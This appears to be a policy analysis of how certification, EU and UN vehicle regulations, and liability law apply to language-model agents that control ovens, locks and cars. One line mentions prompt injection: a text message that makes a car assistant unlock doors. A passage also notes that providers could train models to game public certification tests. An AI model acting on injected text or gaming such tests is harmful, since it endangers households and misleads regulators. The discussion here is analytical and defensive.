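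UL Solutions, the first lead administrator of the American label, filed its letter of withdrawal in December 2025, according to a notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that the withdrawal followed questions from the FCC's head about the company's connections to China. On 13 April 2026, the FCC (2026) chose the ioXt Alliance as the replacement and said that it and the alliance still had to finalise how the programme would work. Buyers cannot infer anything about a product from a missing label until the label is common in shops.

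### What a Matter certificate covers

A Matter logo means that the Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group behind Matter, has certified the product. Before certification, an authorised laboratory tests whether the device follows the specification. Each device carries a digital certificate that a hub can check during setup, which makes it harder to pass off a counterfeit as certified.

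This certification is evidence about interoperability and security. It gives a household good reason to expect that a hub from one company can set the temperature of another company's oven over an encrypted connection. It is not a safety approval, because the laboratory does not check whether the oven's door gets hot enough to burn a child or whether its thermal cut-out works. Appliance standards cover those tests.

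A hub can also be Matter-certified. The tests cover the messages it exchanges with devices, so the certificate stays the same if the owner connects a different language model to the hub. Similarly, "Works with" badges from the large assistant companies show that a device responds correctly to the assistant, but not that the assistant will choose the right device.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. An AI system in a household product is high-risk only if it is a safety component (or is itself the regulated product) and EU law requires a third-party assessment of the product.

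In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. User assistance, automation and convenience, which make up most of what a home agent does, do not count as safety functions. However, an AI system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its provider sells it purely for convenience.

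Under the draft guidelines, a thermostat that learns a household's routine is not a safety component if a mistake would lead only to discomfort or a higher bill. Software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if the appliance's design means a failure could produce carbon monoxide. Smart locks and child locks may or may not be safety components, depending on their design and on whether children or vulnerable people will use them. The European Commission counts wrong outputs and late responses as failures, so an agent choosing the wrong oven could count as a failure.

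How the law treats the AI can depend on whether the product has protection that works independently of it. If a separate limit keeps a heater safe whatever the agent commands, the heater's maker has a good argument that the agent's failure would not endanger anyone. Makers therefore have a legal reason to install the limit as well as an engineering one.

The exception also mentions health and safety but not property, which the general definition includes. An agent that lets a thief into an unoccupied garage might therefore fall outside the exception, although a court could read the two provisions together.

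A connected electric oven probably doesn't meet the requirement for a third-party assessment, since makers can assess the safety of radio equipment themselves. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, a law firm's commentary, warned that the European Commission's draft interprets this requirement broadly. Under the draft, a product also meets it if the maker may assess the product alone only by applying official standards. The security rules for radio equipment work that way, so the broad interpretation might have brought in a great many home devices. However, the Commission published the draft on 19 May, before the Act was amended in July. The Act now excludes products that need a third-party assessment solely for risks other than health and safety, which seems to rule out most of those devices again.

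A gas oven is different because EU law requires an outside body to examine gas appliances. An AI component that could cause such an oven to produce carbon monoxide would probably be high-risk. The main hazard of starting an oven remotely is that something left inside, such as a plastic tray, will burn. This can happen in both gas and electric ovens, but the classification depends on which fuel the oven uses.

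It is also unclear how the Act treats an agent from another company. The draft says that a remote service can be high-risk, but it describes a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of the product. An agent that the oven's maker supplies for remote cooking fits that description, but a general assistant that the owner links to the oven later fits it poorly, even if it sends the same command.

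Powered garage doors generally count as machinery under EU law, and the July regulation moved machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the technical requirements for high-risk AI will go directly into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write them so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

The same date applies to safety components in other household products. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring apply earlier, from 2 December 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, regardless of when the technical standards are ready. The duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the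 year the Act is expected to take full effect.

A high-risk system already on sale when the rules start to apply to it stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing an agent's language model looks like such a change, since the new model interprets every request, but the regulation does not mention this case. The provider of a high-risk system will also need a written agreement with the model's supplier on information and technical access. Makers of other home agents have to negotiate that access and information themselves.

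### Who pays when something goes wrong

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product. Someone who is injured or whose private property is damaged can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

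Suppose an agent misunderstands a request about the dishwasher and starts the oven, which sets fire to the kitchen. The family could claim against the agent's provider because the agent chose the wrong appliance, and against the oven's maker because the oven started with nobody present. If both products were defective and contributed to the fire, the family can recover the full amount from either company. The companies then have to divide that amount between themselves.

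Under the older rules, a maker could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from an update within the maker's control, or from the lack of an update that the product needed to stay safe. A provider that updates an agent with a worse model can therefore be liable for what that model does.

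A family would struggle to prove why a language model made a mistake, but courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. They can presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A provider that kept no record of its agent's commands would have a weak defense.

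The directive does not cover free, open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity, which may include some of the code that hobbyists write for home hubs. It also does not cover an oven sold in 2025, which stays under the old rules. If the owner links that oven to an agent in 2027, the oven and the agent may fall under different laws. A court would have to decide whether an agent that has existed for years counts as a new product when it gets a new model.

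Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but unlike certification, it does not require them to show that an agent is safe before it operates a home device such as an oven.

### What the schemes leave out

In the plastic tray example, the tray melts even though the oven and the agent's command meet the rules. The owner linked the accounts, so the oven accepts the command under the security rules. Someone set the oven to accept remote operation that morning, and the command includes a running time, as the appliance standard requires. The Matter message is in the right format, and the thermostat holds the oven at exactly 200 degrees.

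Every certificate in this example can be accurate, but none of them requires testing whether the agent should have sent the command, or whether it would have sent the same one if the owner had phrased the request differently. The schemes also miss dangers that arise from combining products, such as running the engine with the garage door closed, because each maker submits its own product. They do not account for the names that a household gives its devices.

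The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since December 2024, covers risks that more specific safety laws do not. It requires makers to consider how other items may affect a product, including separate items that change how it works, and to consider functions that learn or evolve. A language-model agent seems to fit this description well, but the regulation sets no error rate or test, so two makers could reach very different conclusions about the same agent.

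### Whether to certify the agent itself

The best reason to certify agents is that device rules can prevent only the problems a device can detect. If an agent unlocks the wrong door, the lock cannot detect that the agent meant to open the garden shed. The agent's software makes that choice, and one agent may control millions of appliances from hundreds of makers. A laboratory could put competing agents through the same thousands of trials, which households cannot do before they buy a speaker, and publish the results.

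There is some precedent for this in UL 325, which already covers control accessories for unattended garage doors as well as the openers. The July regulation also sets codes for the areas of expertise of the outside bodies that assess AI systems, and one code includes "Agentic AI". The EU therefore has a category for assessors of agents, but it has not created a method for assessing a home agent.

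One argument against certification is that a certificate can go out of date as soon as the provider changes the model. However, laboratories could afford to retest an agent after each update. To show with 95% confidence that an agent starts the wrong oven less than once in 10,000 requests, a laboratory would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If each trial took ten seconds, 50 simulators could finish in under two hours.

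Certification trials might not show how an agent would behave in real homes, because they would use simulated homes, with device names and phrasings that the laboratory chose. If the tests became public, providers could train their models to pass them, and an agent might improve on the tests without improving much in real homes. Existing safety benchmarks rank the same models in very different orders, so the choice of test could decide who gets a certificate. A label might also lead appliance makers to spend less on their own protections, which would leave households worse off.

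Open systems are also difficult to certify in practice. A Home Assistant owner can combine a hub from one group, a model from another and scripts from a forum, and no single company could submit that combination for approval.

A narrower certificate, covering only the ordinary software around the model, could avoid much of this. That software enforces permissions, writes the confirmation prompt from the actual command, discards expired commands and keeps the log. A laboratory can test these functions by sending the software bad tool calls directly, and most of the results would still hold if the model changed. The certificate would then support a claim worth printing on the packaging, such as "this agent cannot unlock a door without a code that a person enters". The model's judgement would need a separate, dated test result that states the model version, the types of device and the number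 of trials, and that expires when the provider changes the model.

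## Rules and approval for vehicles

A carmaker in Europe cannot sell a new type of car until a national authority has examined it and granted type approval. Officials can therefore examine a car's language model before the public uses it, which they can rarely do for home devices such as ovens. How closely they examine the model depends on what it controls. An assistant that changes cabin and body functions needs no approval of its own. Driver assistance and automated driving each have their own UN regulations, which require much more evidence. In the United States, no authority approves any of these systems before sale.

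Governments write the UN regulations at a forum in Geneva. Members of a 1958 agreement, including the EU countries, the UK and Japan, accept one another's approvals under these regulations. The United States and China are not members.

### Assistants for cabin and body functions

When an authority approves a car, it examines the parts that the assistant operates, such as lamps, latches and windows. Testers measure how bright the headlamps are and where they point. No UN regulation sets a test of how well a car understands speech, so testers don't check whether the assistant understands different ways of asking it to turn off the reading light. The EU AI Act adds little, since it mostly leaves vehicles to type-approval law.

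Rules about vehicle parts can still block a dangerous command from an agent. The US standard for power windows, which predates language models, limits when a window may close under power. A remote control may close it only from within about 6 metres, or 11 metres if the control needs a clear line of sight. Windows that reverse when they meet an obstruction are exempt from these limits. An assistant running in a data centre may therefore close a parked car's windows only if they reverse when they meet an obstruction, such as a child's hand.

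### Cybersecurity and software updates

Two UN regulations apply whatever the model controls, and both begin with an audit of the carmaker. UN Regulation 155, which covers cyberattacks, requires the carmaker to have a system for managing cybersecurity, including risks from its suppliers. The authority's certificate for that system lasts up to three years. For each type of car, the carmaker must then show that it has identified the threats, protected the car and tested the protection. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks on the servers that cars communicate with. After sale, the carmaker must monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

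The list dates from before prompt injection became a common concern. But a text message that makes an assistant unlock the doors is still an attack, so it belongs in the carmaker's analysis. An authority unfamiliar with prompt injection might not notice if the analysis left it out. Other authorities provide some protection. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, an authority must share its cybersecurity information with the others at least 14 days before it grants a first approval, and they can comment.

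UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to have a process for software updates that records which software each car has, tests each update and determines before release whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the carmaker must ask the authority to extend the approval. Approved software has an identification number, so an inspector can compare the version in the car with the approved version. If a wireless update fails, the car must go back to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

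### Driver assistance that accepts spoken instructions

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must check that the driver is paying attention and give increasingly strong warnings if the driver is not. The approval authority examines the carmaker's safety documents, audits its processes and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. The carmaker must also monitor the system after sale.

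The regulation distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver commands, those that the system proposes and the driver confirms, and those that the system starts itself. "Move to the right lane" is a driver command, but the car must still check for traffic in the new lane before it moves. However, if the model mistakes "right" for "left" and the left lane is clear, the car can pass that check and go the wrong way. An authority could ask about such errors when it examines the safety documents, but the regulation sets no limit on how often they may happen.

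BMW's iX3 can keep its lane with the driver's hands off the wheel and uses eye-tracking to verify lane changes. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany, and possibly in the world, to get approval for such a system under the regulation. A manufacturer that wants drivers to confirm manoeuvres by speech would need comparable evidence that the car acts only on what the driver intends. This is harder to show for speech, because a passenger can also say "change lanes".

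Driver attention is another difficulty. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes from 2024 in which Ford cars with hands-free driver assistance failed to stop for stationary vehicles. It concluded that the drivers relied too much on the system and called for standard performance requirements (NTSB, 2026). Neither crash involved a spoken instruction, but a maker that adds conversation to such a system should test whether drivers watch the road less while they talk to it.

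### Automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 was the first UN regulation to let a driver stop watching the road. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, at first up to 60 km/h and, since an amendment took effect in 2023, up to 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must stop itself. It must also record when the system was active and when it signalled the driver to take over.

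Guidance attached to the regulation describes how a competent and careful driver would respond when another car cuts in. That driver starts braking about 0.75 seconds after recognising the danger and brakes at up to about 7.6 metres per second squared. An automated system should avoid the crashes that such a driver would avoid. The voice-driving models that took two to four seconds on average to choose a script would be far too slow, so a carmaker that used one would need a faster controller for braking.

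### The global rules on automated driving

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping, so in June 2026 governments meeting in Geneva voted on two broader texts for cars that can do all the driving. The texts differ in legal status, though the press often treated them as one new law. As of December 2026, neither is enough by itself to get a car approved.

The first text is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which governments adopted on 24 June. China, the EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan led the work, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation binds carmakers in a country only after that country puts it into national law. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the regulation suits both countries where makers certify their own cars and countries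 with national approval.

UN Regulation 185 has similar content, but other countries must recognise type approvals granted under it. It is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notification. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

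Both texts ask the maker for four things:

- **A safety management system.** The maker shows how it finds hazards, controls changes and learns from incidents, and an auditor checks that it does so.
- **A safety case.** The maker argues, with evidence, that the system can do all the driving safely in the conditions for which it is designed.
- **Tests.** The maker tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
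- **Reporting in service.** The maker monitors the vehicles after sale and reports serious events to the authorities.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the January draft, notes that the text sets no single pass mark for performance. A fixed test would be easier to enforce, but makers could tune their systems to pass it, and no short list of tests could cover everything that happens on a road. Without a fixed test, however, two authorities may accept very different arguments. The target, that a system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, is also open to interpretation. In May 2026 the UK proposed wording on how makers should show that a system meets it. The proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), allows them either to model such a driver, as Regulation 157 does, or to define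 how the system should behave.

That wording is for a guidance document meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, governments may adopt the document in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 could enter into force. Authorities may therefore have no agreed guidance when they handle the first applications.

The new rules also required changes to about ninety older UN regulations, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Many older rules assume that someone is sitting behind a steering wheel.

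The working group has not finished its work on several subjects that matter for language models. Its plans, as recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, leave remote assistance, connectivity and system updates for later. Its agenda for 7 to 11 December 2026 also lists end-to-end systems, in which one trained network turns camera images into driving actions. Vision-language-action models are usually of this kind. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029. Until then, a maker can apply for approval with such a model, but it has to work out for itself what evidence would persuade an authority.

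The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. That seems right, since no authority has yet approved a car under Regulation 185.

### Approval before sale, or recall afterwards

Countries differ most in what happens before the first customer gets a car.

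| | Before sale | After sale | When the car's software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | An authority approves the type of car | Authorities can test cars and order recalls | The maker needs an extension if the update affects an approved feature |
| United States | The maker certifies the car itself | NHTSA investigates defects and can order recalls | The maker needs no approval |
| UK | An authority approves the type, and self-driving cars will also need authorisation | The government will be able to suspend or withdraw the authorisation | The car must continue to meet the terms of both |
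| China | A ministry admits the product after tests against national standards | The market regulator oversees recalls | The maker files the update with the authorities, and some updates need approval |

Regulation 2018/858 is the main EU law on type approval. Since 2022, the EU has also had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, so a maker of driverless shuttles did not have to wait for Regulation 185. At first, these rules covered only small production runs.

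In the United States, carmakers must certify that their cars meet federal standards for parts such as brakes and lights, but no federal standard covers how well a car drives itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can audit a certification afterwards, and it opened an audit of Tesla's certification of the driverless Cybercab after Tesla had begun using the car commercially in Austin.

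NHTSA's other main power is to act on safety defects, even in a car that meets every standard. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver assistance system, covering about 2.9 million cars. The opening document lists 58 incidents, including cars that went through red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Another investigation, which NHTSA (2026) moved to a more detailed stage in March, examines whether the system detects when glare or fog impairs its view and warns the driver in time. As part of it, NHTSA is reviewing the changes Tesla made to that function. A European authority would normally review such changes before release.

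A Waymo recall shows why someone should check whether a software remedy works. The company recalled its robotaxis in December 2025 because they could pass stopped school buses, and reported that it had updated every affected car by 17 November. Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after that date. On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. The American system does catch such failures, but here it took almost a year, and the cars carried passengers throughout.

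The defect system also depends on crash data. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls this reporting essential to NHTSA's work. But the NTSB found that no federal rule requires cars with partial automation to record the necessary data, and that manufacturers may not know about crashes.

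The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate decision about whether a car can drive itself. The government may authorise a car only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The car must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Once it is authorised, a named company is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for that. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before that.

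Under the Act, whether a car counts as driving itself probably depends more on who watches the road than on whether someone gives it spoken instructions. A passenger who says "stop at the next corner" is not monitoring the traffic, so the car can still qualify. It probably does not qualify if it relies on someone to notice that the corner is unsafe.

### China's rules after the headlight crash

Since January 2026, new types of car in China have had to meet national standards on vehicle cybersecurity, software updates and data recording for automated driving. These standards cover mostly the same topics as the UN regulations. China is also writing its own rule on automated driving. Its representative told a UN meeting that the rule builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

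In March 2026, less than two weeks after the Lynk & Co crash, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that China's industry ministry had recently introduced rules requiring physical buttons for critical functions such as turn signals and windscreen wipers. The rules also ban cars that let the driver change gear only by touchscreen. Technical rules usually take longer than two weeks to write, so the work probably began before the crash.

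The agency's report mentions no rule on voice commands and does not name headlights among the functions that need a button, though it cites experts who want lighting and braking to keep physical controls. A headlight switch would have let the Z20's driver restore the lights quickly, but only a rule on the voice command itself, such as one that allows it only in Park, would have kept them on.

Lynk & Co sent its correction to cars within about a day, much faster than a visit to a dealer. Some observers told the agency that defects like this should also lead to formal recalls. Their argument is convincing because a recall creates a public record and gives the regulator a reason to check the remedy. The carmaker can still send the update at once and complete the paperwork later.

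### Driving software added after sale

Approval and certification both apply to the car as it leaves the factory, but owners can modify it afterwards. Some install a device from the American company comma.ai that runs openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that controls speed and keeps the car in its lane. The device works with more than 325 car models, and the company says owners can install it in 15 minutes. Openpilot is ordinary driver assistance, and nobody has linked the crashes described here to a language model.

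NHTSA opened an investigation on 21 September 2026 after five crashes in which cars with comma.ai's openpilot device hit stopped or slow vehicles in their lane. The crashes killed three people and injured 11. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the agency has confirmed openpilot was on in several of the crashes. The agency suspects that openpilot may not have detected the other vehicles or responded to them properly, but it has not decided whether there is a defect.

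One of the crashes shows how hard it can be to tell whose software was driving. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two back-seat passengers died. According to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026), the RAV4 was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers. NHTSA now has to establish which device and software each of the five cars had.

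At least four parties had some influence on that RAV4. Toyota certified the car without the device, comma.ai sold the device, other developers changed the software, and somebody installed it. US law prohibits manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling a car's required safety equipment, but the ban does not cover owners who work on their own cars. In the EU, adding such a device can invalidate the car's approval for road use, depending on national law, but this helps only if an inspector notices the small device behind the windscreen.

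NHTSA's powers cover vehicle equipment as well as vehicles, so it can act against the maker of an added device. An earlier recall shows that equipment can include software. Avride, which fits its automated driving system to existing cars, recalled the system's software on 223 test vehicles because it could steer them into the next lane when that was unsafe. NHTSA had begun investigating the company in May 2026 after 16 crashes, one of which caused an injury. Avride controls its whole fleet, so it can update every car. But if comma.ai corrected openpilot, cars running a modified version would get the correction only if that version's developers copied it and the owners installed it.

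Comma.ai advertises "hands free driving for the car you already have". It has a reasonable defence in that it tells drivers to stay alert, monitors them with a camera in its device, and warns on its website about stationary vehicles, but the website warning does not make the car brake. Ford's factory-fitted system also failed to stop for stationary vehicles in the crashes that the NTSB investigated. Fitting the software at the factory therefore does not solve the technical problem, though it does make clear who has to correct it.

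An owner could add a language model in the same way, by connecting an agent to the device that sends steering commands. The carmaker's approval would contain no evidence about that agent. If the owner had combined free software from several sources, there might also be no company that a regulator could order to recall it.

### When the language model changes after approval

Regulation 156 suits a program that a carmaker writes, tests and sends to its cars. A language model can also change on a supplier's server, with nothing sent to the car. The table applies the regulation to four possible changes. The answers are an interpretation, because no published decision settles them.

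| Change | Does Regulation 156 cover it? | Is a new approval likely? |
|---|---|---|
| The carmaker sends the car a new model for cabin functions | Yes | No, unless the carmaker finds that an approved feature is affected |
| The carmaker sends the car a new model that interprets driving instructions | Yes | Yes, if the approved driver assistance behaves differently |
| A supplier replaces a cloud model for cabin functions | Probably not, because the car's own software stays the same | No |
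| A supplier replaces a cloud model that interprets driving instructions | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes, if the approval documents describe the model |

An update may not be properly examined even when the regulation clearly covers it. For example, a carmaker might send its cars a new language model that can turn the lamps on and off. Because the lighting software has not changed, the carmaker may conclude that the update does not affect the lighting approval. That is true only if the lighting controller rejects dangerous commands. Otherwise, if the new model mistakes "reading light" for the headlights more often than the old one did, the headlights will go out more often. An authority should therefore ask which approved parts the model can operate, as well as which programs the update replaces.

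The regulations are harder to apply to a model that runs in the cloud. Regulation 156 treats software as part of the vehicle's electronic systems, and a computer in a supplier's data centre is not part of those systems. Regulation 155 does extend to servers and suppliers, but it deals with attacks, so it does not cover a supplier that installs a worse model in good faith.

General type-approval law can also cover the replacement of a cloud model. A carmaker must tell the authority when the details in its approval documents change, and its cars must match the approved type. Replacing the model changes those details if the documents list the model and its version as part of the driver assistance. If they list only "a voice service", a supplier could replace the model without contradicting them. Authorities could close much of this gap by requiring carmakers to list the version of any remote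 model that can influence driving.

The carmaker would then need a way to ensure the car uses only that version. It could require the supplier to sign each answer with the model's version, and have the car ignore driving instructions from any version that is not in the approval. The driver would temporarily lose voice control after an unapproved change, which is a minor inconvenience if the ordinary controls still work. The supplier might not want to maintain an old model for years. An old model may also have security flaws, so the carmaker needs a fast way to get urgent fixes approved. It could apply these rules only to driving and let the model that picks the music change freely.

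If a cloud model helps an automated driving system to make driving decisions, the system's safety case has to cover the model, the connection and what the car does when the connection fails. When a new model replaces the old one, the maker must review the safety case and probably repeat tests. But authorities have little common guidance on how large a change needs their agreement, because the UN working group left system updates and connectivity, among other topics, for later.

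In the United States, a carmaker can replace either kind of model without prior approval, and NHTSA can investigate if the result is dangerous. Avride's recall concerned software installed on vehicles, so it does not settle whether a model on another company's server would count as equipment. The carmaker would probably remain responsible, because it sold a car that follows the server's commands.

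After a crash, investigators would also have to find out which model had answered the driver. They could not learn this from the car's own software version, and the supplier might have replaced the model since the crash. A carmaker can easily solve this by storing the model's version with each command the car receives, in a log that survives a crash.
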